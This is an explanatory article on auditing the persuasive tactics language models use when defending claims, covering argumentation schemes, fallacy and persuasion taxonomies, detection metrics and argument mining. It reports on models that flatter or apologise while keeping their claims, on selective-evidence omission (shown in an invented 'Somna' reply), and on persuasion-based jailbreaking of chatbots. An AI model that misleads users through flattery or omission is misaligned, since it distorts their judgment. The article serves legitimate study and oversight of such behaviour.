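# Auditing the rhetorical tactics language models use when defending claims

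## What an audit of rhetorical tactics examines

An audit of rhetorical tactics is a systematic study of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, support the claims they make. Their replies often defend a claim, such as that a symptom is probably harmless or that one savings account is better than another. Some replies cite experts or statistics, others draw comparisons, and quite a few reassure or flatter the reader. Auditors collect many replies, identify the persuasive steps in each and sort those steps into types. They then count how often each type appears and assess whether the reasoning is sound. The approach draws on philosophy, which has studied good and bad arguments since antiquity, and on computational linguistics, which supplies the tools for sorting thousands of texts.

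### Claims, reasons and moves

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* defines an argument as a collection of propositions in which some are reasons for another. The reasons are the premises, and the proposition they support is the conclusion, or claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains that the premises of a deductive argument are meant to guarantee the conclusion, while those of other arguments only make it more likely.

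Logicians call a deductive argument sound when its premises are true and guarantee its conclusion. Almost nothing a chatbot writes about pensions or vitamins could meet that standard, so an audit needs a looser one, under which an argument is sound if its reasons are true and support the claim about as strongly as the reply suggests.

People also persuade each other without arguing, so the basic unit of an audit is the move, a step in a reply that serves to win acceptance for a claim. Moves include arguments, such as citing an expert, and steps that give no reason to accept the claim, such as praising the user. A tactic is a type of move, and the term is neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many fallacies are faulty versions of reasonable arguments. For example, attacking a person's character is usually a poor way to rebut a claim, but a witness's honesty is relevant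 when the claim depends on their testimony.

Two texts can reach the same conclusion by different tactics. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two messages against plastic pollution, one built on statistics and institutional sources and the other on urgency and threat. A single score for persuasiveness would hide this difference. The paper's system measures 15 dimensions of persuasive language, including one for evidence, which detects statistics, named entities and attributions to sources. The paper notes that a high score does not show that a statement is true or an inference valid. A long persuasive reply often contains both sound and unsound parts.

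### The Somna exchange

An invented example shows how the mixture arises. A user asks a model about Somna, a fictional supplement, and the model answers that Somna improves sleep. The user objects that this sounds like advertising. The model keeps its claim, and its second reply contains four moves:

- (a) It states that sleep specialists recommend Somna.
- (b) It compares the body to a phone that needs recharging every night.
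- (c) It cites four clinical trials in which people who took Somna slept better.
- (d) It apologises for any confusion and praises the user for asking such a thoughtful question.

The appeal to specialists is an argument from expert opinion, one of the recurring patterns of everyday reasoning that philosophers call argumentation schemes. It could be sound, depending on whether the specialists exist, whether most of their colleagues agree with them and whether the manufacturer pays them.

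The phone comparison is an argument by analogy. In such an argument, the speaker notes that two things are alike in certain respects and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The argument's strength depends on whether the resemblance is relevant. A body and a phone both run down during the day and recover overnight, which illustrates why people need sleep. But the user never doubted that people need sleep, and the comparison gives no reason to think that this particular supplement helps.

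Of the ten trials of Somna, four were favourable, five were unfavourable and one was inconclusive. The reply describes the four favourable trials accurately but omits the other six, so the move misleads readers without stating anything false. This tactic is called selective evidence, which means presenting true evidence for a claim while omitting known, relevant evidence against it.

The apology and the praise offer no reasons, so they are neither sound nor unsound. They may still lead the user to think that the model has reconsidered.

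### Supporting, holding and arguing a side

The Somna reply comes after an objection, but models also defend claims that nobody has disputed. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) studies everyday conversations in which users wanted information or advice. In one of its examples, a student with depression asks how to cope with unfinished assignments. The reply mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, which the paper classes as social proof, and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, which it classes as evidence-based persuasion. The advice may well be good, but the student asked for help and may not notice that the reply also contains persuasion.

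When a user objects, a model can keep, change or drop its claim. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies that 14 models gave after a simulated user disputed their answers. They separately recorded what happened to the claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how it treated the user and what support it offered. The replies validated the user through apology, praise or agreement in 85% of cases, yet kept the original claim in 65%. About a third of the replies explicitly apologized, and 59% of those left the claim unchanged. The Somna reply also validates the user while keeping its claim.

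A model can be right to hold firm. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions in that study were correct, so changing one would usually have made it worse. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 131 correct answers to 49 after a prompt asserting "You are wrong!", while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 169 to 166. GPT-4 defended its answers more and more insistently when business consultants challenged it, according to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

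A model may also argue for a side assigned to it. In what safety researchers call debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers study this as a possible way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement about a little-known technology and another copy a false one. Each wrote three short turns. In a comparison condition, a lone "consultant" argued for one statement, true or false, and the judge could question it. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but showed no real change with the consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weaker language models had mixed results as judges, and in most settings debate brought them no comparable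 gain.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) notes that debaters need not believe the case they are assigned, and finds that they argue more persuasively when the assigned side matches their prior belief. How an auditor reads a label therefore depends on the setting. A debater's job is to argue one side, and its opponent can bring up the five unfavourable trials. The label "selective evidence" also fits the Somna health conversation, but it is much more worrying there because the user has no opponent to bring up those trials.

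### The audit as a chain

An audit has six steps: collect replies, split them into moves, label each move, judge whether it is sound, count the results and act on the counts. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake affects every later step.

Auditors must choose between control and realism when they collect replies. Poungpeth and colleagues simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit and varying the topic and the simulated user's style of response. Alnasser and colleagues exerted more control by keeping each model's first answer fixed and applying different challenges to it, so that differences in the final reply came from the challenge. But a scripted user may object to a correct answer in a way that few real users would.

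Splitting is the task of argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims, reasons and the links between them. *ArgBench* (2026) describes a traditional sequence: find the spans of text that have an argumentative function, classify them, then decide which belong to the same argument. An auditor can label whole replies instead, but a reply that both concedes and holds its position then gets one label or several mixed together. The Somna reply, for example, would be hard to classify as a single unit. Such replies are common. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models correcting users' factual errors mixed affirmation with correction in ways that obscured the correction.

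Labelling requires a list of tactics with definitions and a detector, which is any system that assigns the labels. The detector is often a judge, meaning a language model prompted to label or score another model's output. If its instructions are loose, the judge may reward or punish persuasiveness in general. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses prompts that guard against this when judging a model that plays a prosecutor trying to convince a juror of a defendant's guilt. Each prompt names and defines one technique, gives an example from another topic, and asks only whether the prosecutor's text fits the definition.

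Judging whether a move is sound is a separate task that often requires material from outside the reply. For misrepresentation, the same work gives the judge the evidence in the case and excludes three things: invented evidence, which belongs under false information; an accurate restatement followed by an aggressive inference; and general talk of overwhelming proof that misstates no particular item. By that definition, the Somna reply does not misrepresent the four trials, and an auditor can find its fault only by learning that the other six exist.

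Many audits go straight from labelling to counting. Poungpeth and colleagues report how often each technique appears by model and by topic, and they warn that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades anyone. It also does not show that anything is wrong, since their list includes logical appeal. A developer might use counts to compare two versions of a model, to send suspicious replies to a human reviewer or to decide what training should reward. Which uses are reasonable depends on whether the audit has established only how often a technique appears, or also whether it persuades people and whether its use is wrong.

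An overseer could also check the facts in each reply and stop there, which would be simpler. There are several reasons to go further:

- A fact-checker would pass all four statements about the Somna trials, because all four are true.
- An apology contains nothing to check, yet users may read it as a correction, as Alnasser and colleagues warn.
- Appeals to logic, emotion and credibility call for different responses, as Gong and colleagues argue, so it helps to know which one a model is using.
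- Supervisors sometimes have to judge claims outside their own expertise, and then the argument in front of them may be most of what they have to go on.

### Measuring the labels

A count is only as reliable as the labels it is based on, so auditors test the labels with a few standard measures. Suppose an expert reads 100 arguments and finds 20 fallacious and 80 sound. A detector then labels the same 100.

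| | Expert: fallacious | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Detector does not flag | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are correct, here 16 out of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the real fallacies that the detector finds, here 16 out of 20, or 0.80. Raising one tends to lower the other. A detector that flags everything, for example, has perfect recall but poor precision. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.73 in this case. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook on information retrieval explains why an ordinary average would be misleading. If one document in 10,000 is relevant and a search engine returns all 10,000, the ordinary average of its precision and recall is about 50%, while the harmonic mean is 0.02%.

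The false-positive rate is the share of sound arguments that the detector flags as fallacious, which here is 8 out of 80, or 10%. At a given false-positive rate, a larger share of the flags are wrong when fallacies are rarer. Among 1,000 arguments with only 20 fallacies, the same detector would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 98 sound arguments, so its precision would drop to 14%. Accuracy would be misleading here too, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 98% of those arguments correctly.

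All these measures treat the expert as correct. Experts disagree, however, and kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The same table can be used to compare two annotators, with the second in place of the detector. Suppose they agree that 16 of 100 arguments are fallacious and 72 are sound, so observed agreement is 0.88. One annotator flags 24% of the arguments and the other flags 20%. By chance, they would both flag 4.8% and both pass 60.8%, so chance agreement is 0.656. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656), or 0.65.

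Opinions differ on whether that level of agreement is good. The Stanford NLP Group's *Assessing relevance* gives a rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.8 is good, 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is a dubious basis for an evaluation. But Alnasser and colleagues describe an overall kappa of 0.67 between their judge and a human expert as substantial.

The method of averaging also matters when the list of tactics is long. A macro average gives every tactic equal weight, however rare, while a micro average pools all the decisions, so common cases dominate. Two annotators in the study by Poungpeth and colleagues labelled 53 replies, and their kappa was 0.85 by the micro average and 0.60 by the macro average.

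## The label sets: schemes, fallacies and persuasion techniques

Auditors need a list of tactics before they can count any, and the list they choose determines much of what they find. An auditor looking only for fallacies will miss sound appeals to experts, and one looking only for arguments will miss apologies. Most lists in use come from three traditions: argumentation schemes collected by philosophers, textbook fallacies that computational linguists turned into training data, and taxonomies of persuasion techniques from researchers on propaganda and social influence.

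### Walton's argumentation schemes

Listing patterns of argument goes back to Aristotle's *Topics*. The modern lists owe most to the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who published a set of schemes in 1996 and a much larger compendium with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008. *Argumentation Schemes* (Macagno, Walton and Reed, 2017) explains that most schemes fit neither deductive logic nor the standard mathematics of probability, because a scheme's conclusion holds only until someone raises a good objection. Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions that mark the weak points of that type of argument. A critic who has no counterargument can use these questions to look for one.

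Macagno and colleagues count more than 60 schemes in the 2008 compendium, while *Argument Schemes and Argument Mining* gives 96 and adds that the total depends on how one treats subtypes.

Argument from expert opinion has two premises:

- **Major premise:** E is an expert in field S, and claim A belongs to that field.
- **Minor premise:** E asserts that A is true.
- **Conclusion:** A is true.

Six critical questions go with it. The wording below paraphrases *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Walton's questions for 18 schemes that occur in political debates.

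| Critical question | Applied to the Somna reply |
|---|---|
| Is the source a credible expert? | Who are the "sleep specialists", and how did they qualify? |
| Does the claim fall within the expert's field? | Do they study supplements, or only sleep apnoea? |
| What did the expert actually claim? | Did they recommend Somna, or just more sleep? |
| Is the expert honest and reliable? | Does the manufacturer pay them? |
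| Do other experts agree? | Is this the usual view among sleep specialists? |
| Does the expert have evidence? | Which trials do they rely on? |

The Somna reply names no specialist, so a reader can make little progress with any question except the one about other experts.

Argument from analogy also has two premises:

- **Similarity premise:** Case 1 is similar to case 2.
- **Base premise:** A is true in case 1.
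- **Conclusion:** A is true in case 2.

Favero and colleagues give three critical questions for it. Are the cases alike in the respects that matter? Do they differ in ways that undermine the comparison? Is A well established in the first case? The 2008 compendium also includes the question of whether another case resembles the first but lacks feature A.

The verdict on the Somna analogy depends on what A is. If A is "needs to recharge every night", the argument passes but is irrelevant. If A is "needs a product in order to recharge", the argument fails, because a phone cannot recharge without a charger but most bodies recover without a supplement.

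The scheme label alone doesn't show whether an argument is good. "Argument from expert opinion" describes both a cardiologist's advice about heart drugs and a film star's physician endorsing a detox tea, and only the critical questions separate them. A later section discusses whether a detector can apply those questions.

### Fallacy lists

A fallacy label means that an argument is flawed. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, pair each fallacy with one scheme and one critical question that the argument fails. In their example, an argument about the climate is valid when it cites a named climatologist, but if it cites a talk-show host instead, it fails the question about expertise and becomes the fallacy textbooks call appeal to authority.

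Three datasets supply the lists that classifiers most often learn:

- **LOGIC** (Jin and colleagues, 2022) has 13 types: faulty generalisation, false causality, circular reasoning, appeal to popularity, personal attack, appeal to emotion, false dilemma, equivocation (a shift in the meaning of a word), extension (attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim), relevance (changing the subject), credibility, errors of deductive form, and a loose category of "intentional" fallacies.
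- **MAFALDA** (Helwe and colleagues, 2024) has 23 types in three groups. The emotional group contains appeals to positive emotion, anger, fear, pity, ridicule and worse problems. The logical group contains causal oversimplification, circular reasoning, equivocation, false analogy, false causality, false dilemma, hasty generalisation, slippery slope, straw man and division (assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts). The credibility group contains personal attack, guilt by association, "you too", and appeals to popularity, false authority, nature and tradition.
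- **CoCoLoFa** (Yeh and colleagues, 2024) has eight types: appeals to authority, the majority, nature, tradition and worse problems, plus false dilemma, hasty generalisation and slippery slope.

The lists overlap, but none contains all of another. Slippery slope has its own type in MAFALDA and CoCoLoFa but not in LOGIC, and only MAFALDA has a type for bad analogies. Singh and colleagues matched five of CoCoLoFa's eight types directly to schemes in Walton's catalogue, but false dilemma, appeal to nature and appeal to worse problems fit less cleanly. An appeal to worse problems, for example, changes the subject by dismissing a complaint because other people suffer more, and it is hard to say which scheme it misuses.

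The bigger limitation for an audit is that these lists have no labels for good arguments. LOGIC has no class for valid arguments, so a classifier trained only on its labels must label every argument a fallacy. CoCoLoFa and MAFALDA each have a single "none" class for all text without a fallacy, so a careful citation of a medical guideline gets the same label as "Great question!".

### Persuasion taxonomies

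Aristotle divided the means of persuasion into ethos, pathos and logos. *Dharma, Data and Deception* (Munir, Kandala and colleagues, 2026) glosses these as credibility, emotion and logic. In the Somna reply, the specialists appeal to ethos, the trials and the phone to logos, and the praise mainly to pathos. MAFALDA's three groups follow the same division. This division sorts tactics by how they work on an audience, and both honest and dishonest speakers use all three kinds of appeal.

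Modern taxonomies are much finer-grained. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng and colleagues collected 40 techniques from social science to test whether persuasive wording could get chatbots to answer harmful requests. Poungpeth and colleagues later applied the list to chatbots' own replies.

| Family | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Information | Evidence-based persuasion, logical appeal |
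| Credibility | Expert endorsement, non-expert testimonial, authority endorsement |
| Norms | Social proof, injunctive norm |
| Commitment | Foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face, public commitment |
| Relationship | Alliance building, complimenting, shared values, relationship leverage, loyalty appeals |
| Exchange | Favour, negotiation |
| Appraisal | Encouragement, affirmation |
| Emotion | Positive emotional appeal, negative emotional appeal, storytelling |
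| Information bias | Anchoring, priming, framing, confirmation bias |
| Linguistic | Reciprocity, compensation |
| Scarcity | Supply scarcity, time pressure |
| Reflection | Reflective thinking |
| Threat | Threats |
| Deception | False promises, misrepresentation, false information |
| Social sabotage | Rumours, social punishment, creating dependency, exploiting weakness, discouragement |

Another taxonomy grew out of work on propaganda in the news. It began in 2019 with 18 techniques for English articles and has since expanded to 25, which Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, applied to parliamentary debates and Telegram posts. The techniques fall under six strategies:

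- **Attack on reputation:** name-calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation.
- **Justification:** flag-waving, and appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice.
- **Distraction:** straw man, whataboutism, red herring, appeal to pity.
- **Simplification:** causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence.
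- **Call:** slogans, conversation killers (phrases that shut down discussion), appeal to time.
- **Manipulative wording:** loaded language, vagueness, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition.

The last two strategies, by definition, cover text that is not really an argument, which Walton's schemes do not. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) also applies the six strategies to forum debates and to a collection that includes arguments written by language models.

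Some newer sets try to separate safe persuasion from unsafe. *SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes appeals to reason and evidence, which help people think, from manipulation, which exploits their mental shortcuts. It classes empirical evidence, logical appeal, personal disclosure and persuasive questions as rational persuasion. The techniques it classes as manipulative are authority appeal, negative emotional appeal, othering (setting "us" against "them"), scarcity, social conformity and status quo bias.

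The placement of appeals to authority is hard to defend. People do defer to authority by habit, but a layperson has no better option on most medical questions, and deferring is reasonable under Walton's scheme when the critical questions have good answers. Munir and colleagues used their own set of 14 tactics to study 100 YouTube videos that promoted or debunked cow urine as a health remedy. The debunkers relied on authority and rebuttal, while the promoters relied mostly on claims that the remedy works and is popular. A monitor that treated every appeal to authority as manipulation would therefore have flagged many of the debunkers.

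### What each set covers

The next table applies these definitions to the Somna reply, with the apology and the praise on separate lines. It adds three tactics a chatbot could easily use when challenged: hedging, flooding the user with data and changing the subject.

| Move | Walton's schemes | Fallacy lists | Zeng's 40 techniques | The 25 news and political techniques | SafePersuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
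| (a) Specialists recommend Somna | Expert opinion | Appeal to authority, if it fails | Expert endorsement | Appeal to authority, sound or not | Authority appeal (manipulation) |
| (b) The body is like a phone | Analogy | False analogy, if it fails (MAFALDA) | Logical appeal, for want of a closer label | False equivalence, if it fails | Logical appeal, for want of a closer label |
| (c) Four good trials, six omitted | Argument from example; no label for the omission | Hasty generalisation, at best | Evidence-based persuasion | None | Empirical evidence (rational) |
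| (d) Apology | None | None | None | None | None |
| (d) Praise | None | Appeal to emotion, at a stretch | Complimenting | None | None |
| Hedging | None | None | None | Vagueness, if intentional | None |
| Flooding with data | None | None | Evidence-based persuasion | Vagueness, if it confuses | Empirical evidence (rational) |
| Changing the subject | None | Relevance (LOGIC) | None | Red herring, whataboutism | None |

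Row (c) is a reason to worry about relying on a safe/unsafe split. The omission of six trials is the most misleading thing in the reply, but SafePersuasion's definitions class it as rational. They class the appeal to specialists as manipulation, even though it might be sound. Kong and colleagues excluded misinformation from their set, but a misinformation label would not catch the omission either.

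Walton's schemes do better here, but only because of their critical questions. For argument from example, Favero and colleagues include the questions of whether the example is representative and whether significant counterexamples exist. An auditor who knows about the missing trials could use either question to identify the omission.

None of these sets has a label for apology, probably because they originated in work on politicians and forum users, who seldom apologise to the people they are trying to convince. Chatbots apologise often, and Alnasser and colleagues capture this in their separate record of how a reply treats the user.

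Hedging is also awkward to label, because a sentence like "Somna may help some people" could be an honest report of weak evidence or a way to avoid ever being wrong. Piskorski and colleagues' label for vagueness requires intent, which an auditor can rarely establish for a person, let alone for a model. The label sets miss flooding because their labels apply to one item at a time. Twenty accurate statistics would each get an acceptable label, even if together they lead the user to give up checking. Munir and colleagues' label for scientific jargon comes close, but it covers vocabulary rather than volume.

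Changing the subject is the best covered of the five test cases, at least in the label sets built for political speech. Piskorski and colleagues list red herrings and whataboutism among the techniques their annotators found hardest, because in a complex debate the new topic often seems relevant. A chatbot that answers a question about Somna's trials with general advice on sleep hygiene would pose the same problem.

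### Does "logical appeal" mean the logic is good?

"Logical appeal" was the most common label in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit, applying to 68.9% of the models' turns. Whether this means they reasoned well depends on what the label requires.

A passage needs very little to count as a logical appeal. Zeng and colleagues define the technique as influencing people through logic, reasoning or a logical format. The prompt that Poungpeth and colleagues gave their judge includes an example passage that explains how nicotine patches reduce cravings and likens them to a safer, slower way for the brain to adjust. The judge is to label this a logical appeal because the speaker explains the idea step by step. The example doesn't involve checking the pharmacology or labelling the comparison separately.

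The label "logical appeal" means that a passage has the form of reasoning, and an auditor cannot infer from it whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose a reply argues that Somna should help the user fall asleep faster because it contains an ingredient that shortens the time people take to fall asleep. The passage would get the same label even if the ingredient had no such effect, or if the dose were a hundredth of what the trials used.

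Kong and colleagues' definition is a little stricter, since it mentions both reasoning and evidence. But the forum comments in their dataset are between 70 and 200 characters long, which leaves little room for evidence, and 723 of the 1,887 still received the label.

Labels that sound like accusations don't always mean that the reasoning is faulty. Piskorski and colleagues state that their "appeal to authority" label covers both valid and invalid authorities. Another worked example in Poungpeth and colleagues' prompt gives "confirmation bias" as the correct label for a reply that correctly agrees with the user that deaths from smoking are tragically common. Other labels do by definition mean that the reasoning is faulty, including the types on the fallacy lists and some of the 25 political techniques, such as false equivalence and causal oversimplification. Even so, the reliability of these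 labels depends on how well the reasoning was checked.

### Can schemes be told apart in a principled way?

Walton's catalogue grew from examples. As Macagno and colleagues describe the method, scholars outline a scheme from the literature, try it on many real arguments and adjust it until it fits. This keeps the schemes close to ordinary speech but does not guarantee that any two are distinct.

The labels in these sets often overlap. In *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, Walton and Macagno (2015) discuss a visitor who asks a passer-by the way to City Hall. Students tend to call this an argument from expert opinion, since the passer-by knows the streets. Walton and Macagno classify it as an argument from position to know, a broader scheme that includes expert opinion, because knowing a town is not expertise in the sense a court would accept. Favero and colleagues' list of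 18 has separate entries for consequences, positive consequences, negative consequences, and appeals to fear and danger. "If you keep sleeping badly, your heart will suffer, so take Somna" fits at least three of them.

Joel Katzav and Chris Reed made this objection in *On Argumentation Schemes and the Natural Classification of Arguments* (2004), using Walton's schemes to illustrate why a new approach to classification was needed. They held that an argument represents one fact as "conveying" another, for example by causing it. Roughly, two arguments belong to the same type only if they represent the same relation of conveyance in the same way. Reed later co-wrote the 2008 compendium.

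The complaint has some merit. Macagno and colleagues themselves show that a single causal link, between fever and fast breathing, can support five different arguments. For example, one can infer fast breathing from fever, rule out fever because the breathing is normal, or suspect fever because the breathing is fast. A scheme such as "cause to effect" combines a relation between things with a form of inference, and it covers only the most typical combination. Macagno and colleagues also find mixed criteria in rival systems. In Stephen Toulmin's classification, some classes are based on a kind of reasoning, such as analogy, and others on a subject matter, such as authority.

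In his Periodic Table of Arguments, Jean Wagemans tries to remove the guesswork from classification by deriving each type of argument from three features. An argument is first-order if its premise and conclusion are both about the world, and second-order if its premise is about the claim itself, such as who asserted it. It is a subject argument if the subject changes between premise and conclusion, and a predicate argument if the predicate changes. The premise and the conclusion are each a statement of fact, value or policy. That gives 2 × 2 × 9, or 36, combinations. "Specialists say that Somna works" is second-order. The phone comparison is a first-order subject argument, because the subject changes from phone to body while the predicate, needing to recharge, stays the same. The table classifies arguments but doesn't include tests of soundness, so the analyst has to supply them.

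Macagno's alternative classifies arguments on two axes, goal and basis. The goal is what the speaker wants from the conclusion, such as agreement that something is true or a decision to act. The basis is what supports the conclusion, which may be the subject matter itself or an outside source. *A Means-End Classification Of Argumentation Schemes* (2014) develops this approach, and Singh and colleagues report that a 2026 shared task on fallacy detection used the two axes to pick sound arguments that resemble fallacies. Making two choices is much easier than making sixty, but the passer-by and the sleep specialist get the same classification, even though the passer-by should face questions about local knowledge and the specialist about qualifications and funding.

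Walton and Macagno argue that a classification serves a purpose, so biologists rightly sort animals more finely than lawyers do. That seems right for audits too, and it suggests keeping two schemes apart when they call for different critical questions and merging them when they do not. This rule would separate the passer-by from the specialist and would probably reduce Favero and colleagues' three entries for consequences to one.

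### Fine labels and usable ones

Short lists of schemes leave too many arguments unclassified. Walton and Macagno describe a study of a provincial election in Ontario in which six people tried to fit candidates' arguments into 14 schemes. More than a third fitted none. The researchers had to add other existing schemes to the list and propose two new ones, one for complaints that a policy is unfair and one for accusations that an opponent has the wrong priorities.

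Long lists of labels are harder to use. Macagno and colleagues acknowledge that argument-mining researchers find Walton's set too large to use easily, and that students often cannot tell the schemes apart. Some of the 25 political techniques are also hard to distinguish. "Casting doubt" targets a person's competence and "questioning the reputation" targets their character, but a remark that a minister has failed for twenty years attacks both to some degree. A later section covers how far annotators agree on such labels.

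Rare labels are a further problem, because a handful of cases is too few to train or test a detector. Walton and Macagno report that five schemes accounted for 61% of all occurrences in one collection of about 660 annotated arguments. Piskorski and colleagues' corpus contains 1,110 instances of loaded language but only 74 of false equivalence. SafePersuasion has seven authority appeals and three cases of status quo bias, so a detector's score on either is almost meaningless. Lawrence, Visser and colleagues note in *A Decision Tree for Annotating Argumentation Scheme Corpora* that public collections often cover only a small selection of schemes. They propose guiding annotators to a label through a series of questions, so that annotators don't have to remember the whole catalogue.

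Two-level sets are a compromise, because an auditor can use the broad category when the narrow one is doubtful. But broad categories can hide distinctions an auditor needs. In the political set, for example, "justification" covers both citing the central bank and appealing to prejudice.

An auditor of replies like the one about Somna would probably do better with a short list of labels made for that purpose. The list could have one label each for expert opinion, analogy, evidence from studies, apology, praise, hedging and change of subject. A separate field could record whether each argument has satisfactory answers to its critical questions. Flooding and selective evidence would need separate fields for the whole reply, because no single sentence contains them.

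## From a reply to labelled moves: argument mining, judges and probes

An auditor must find the moves in a reply before labelling them. Argument mining finds the moves that give reasons, and a detector then labels them. The detector can be a classifier trained on labelled examples, a language model that follows a written prompt, or a probe, which uses a model's internal activations instead of its words.

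### Mining the Somna reply

Suppose the model's second reply about Somna reads:

> Sleep specialists recommend Somna. Your body is like a phone that needs recharging every night, and in four clinical trials people who took Somna slept better. I'm sorry for any confusion, and thank you for asking such a thoughtful question.

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, break argument mining into up to 12 steps, eight of them optional, and prompt a language model separately at each stage. The table applies the main steps to the Somna reply. Its last row, the scheme, is not part of their system and needs a separate detector.

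| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | The reply and the model's first answer | (0) Somna improves sleep; (1) specialists recommend it; (2) the body is like a phone; (3) four trials found better sleep; (4) the apology; (5) the praise |
| Claims and reasons | Spans 0 to 5 | Claim: 0. Reasons: 1, 2 and 3. Neither: 4 and 5 |
| Linking | The claim and the three reasons | Three separate links: 1 to 0, 2 to 0 and 3 to 0 |
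| Unstated premises | Each link | For 1: what specialists recommend usually works. For 2: the body, like a phone, needs something from outside to recharge. For 3: the four trials are typical of all trials of Somna |
| Scheme | Each completed argument | Expert opinion, analogy, example |

**Segmentation** has to split some sentences, because the second and third each contain two moves. Pirozelli and colleagues' system can also merge spans that make the same point and rewrite each span so that it makes sense alone. If the reply had said "they recommend it", the system would rewrite the span to name the specialists and Somna.

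**Separating claims from reasons** is difficult here because the second reply defends a claim that the model stated only in its first answer. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It identified the main conclusion in 92.5% of them but could not handle unstated conclusions. An auditor should therefore give the system the whole conversation.

At this point the system filters out whatever contributes nothing to the argument, including the apology and the praise. That suits a logician, but an auditor would lose the moves that Alnasser and colleagues found in most replies to a challenge. The auditor has to keep the discarded spans and pass them to a detector that has labels for them.

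**Linking** starts from the main claim. The system identifies which spans support or attack it, then which spans support or attack those, and so on until none are left. It also records whether reasons work separately or only in combination. The specialists and the trials are separate reasons, so if the specialists turned out to be invented, the trials would still give the claim some support.

Attacks are either rebuttals or undercuts. Pirozelli and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. "The lawn isn't wet" is a rebuttal, because it denies the premise. "The sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut, because it accepts the premise but offers another explanation, so the conclusion no longer follows. The user's complaint that the first Somna answer sounds like advertising is closer to an undercut, because it gives a reason to distrust the source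 without denying any particular fact. If the auditor includes the complaint in the analysis, the diagram will show that nothing in the second reply answers it.

**Supplying unstated premises** is the step most likely to expose the missing trials. The argument from the four trials assumes they are typical, and they are not. If the system writes that premise down, an auditor can check it. But the system might instead supply "clinical trials are good evidence", which is true but doesn't help the auditor. Pirozelli and colleagues warn that this step can produce trivial premises, although two annotators gave its output an average of 2.86 out of 3 on the textbook arguments.

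**Assigning a scheme** then determines which critical questions the auditor should ask about each argument.

### How an early error spreads

If the system treats the second sentence as one span, the phone and the trials share a single link to the claim, and a detector that gives each span one label can record only one of them. The audit's counts then omit the analogy if the label goes to the trials, while nobody checks whether the trials are typical if it goes to the analogy.

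Small error rates also compound. If each of the five steps were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, only 59% of moves would be handled correctly at every step.

Pirozelli and colleagues measured how much errors in identifying spans lower performance on two public collections, one of medical trial abstracts and one of student essays. They ran a basic version of their system from start to finish, then ran it again with spans marked by human annotators. They scored both runs using F1.

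| Collection | Finding spans | Linking, with the system's own spans | Linking, with human spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial abstracts | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Student essays | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.23 |

The near-zero score for the essays partly reflects strict marking. A span counted as correct only if it matched the human one exactly, and a link between two inexact spans counted as wrong. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted spans with a similarity of at least 0.6, the F1 for finding spans rose to about 0.82 on the essays and 0.68 on the abstracts. The system had mostly found the right passages, but its start and end points differed from the annotators'.

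Some of this matters little for an audit. A span with a stray "and" at the front will probably still get the right label. Merging two moves is more serious, and on the textbook arguments the system often merged sentences that the author had kept apart.

An older system by Morio and colleagues (2022) was better at finding exact spans, scoring 0.71 on the abstracts and 0.85 on the essays. The newer system was better at linking spans in the abstracts, scoring 0.52 against 0.40. But that comparison favours the newer system, which was given human-marked spans while the older one had to find its own.

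Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that repeated runs produced considerably different structures for the same argument. An auditor comparing two models, or two detectors, should choose one segmentation first and keep it fixed. Otherwise, a difference in the counts may come from how the text was split.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to assign labels from labelled examples. Early systems relied on hand-designed features, such as the presence of particular words. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites Feng and Hirst (2011) as an example of computational work that classifies text by Walton's schemes. Lawrence and Reed (2016) trained classifiers to recognise the parts of a scheme, such as the premise that someone is an expert. Finding these parts could help reveal the argument's structure.

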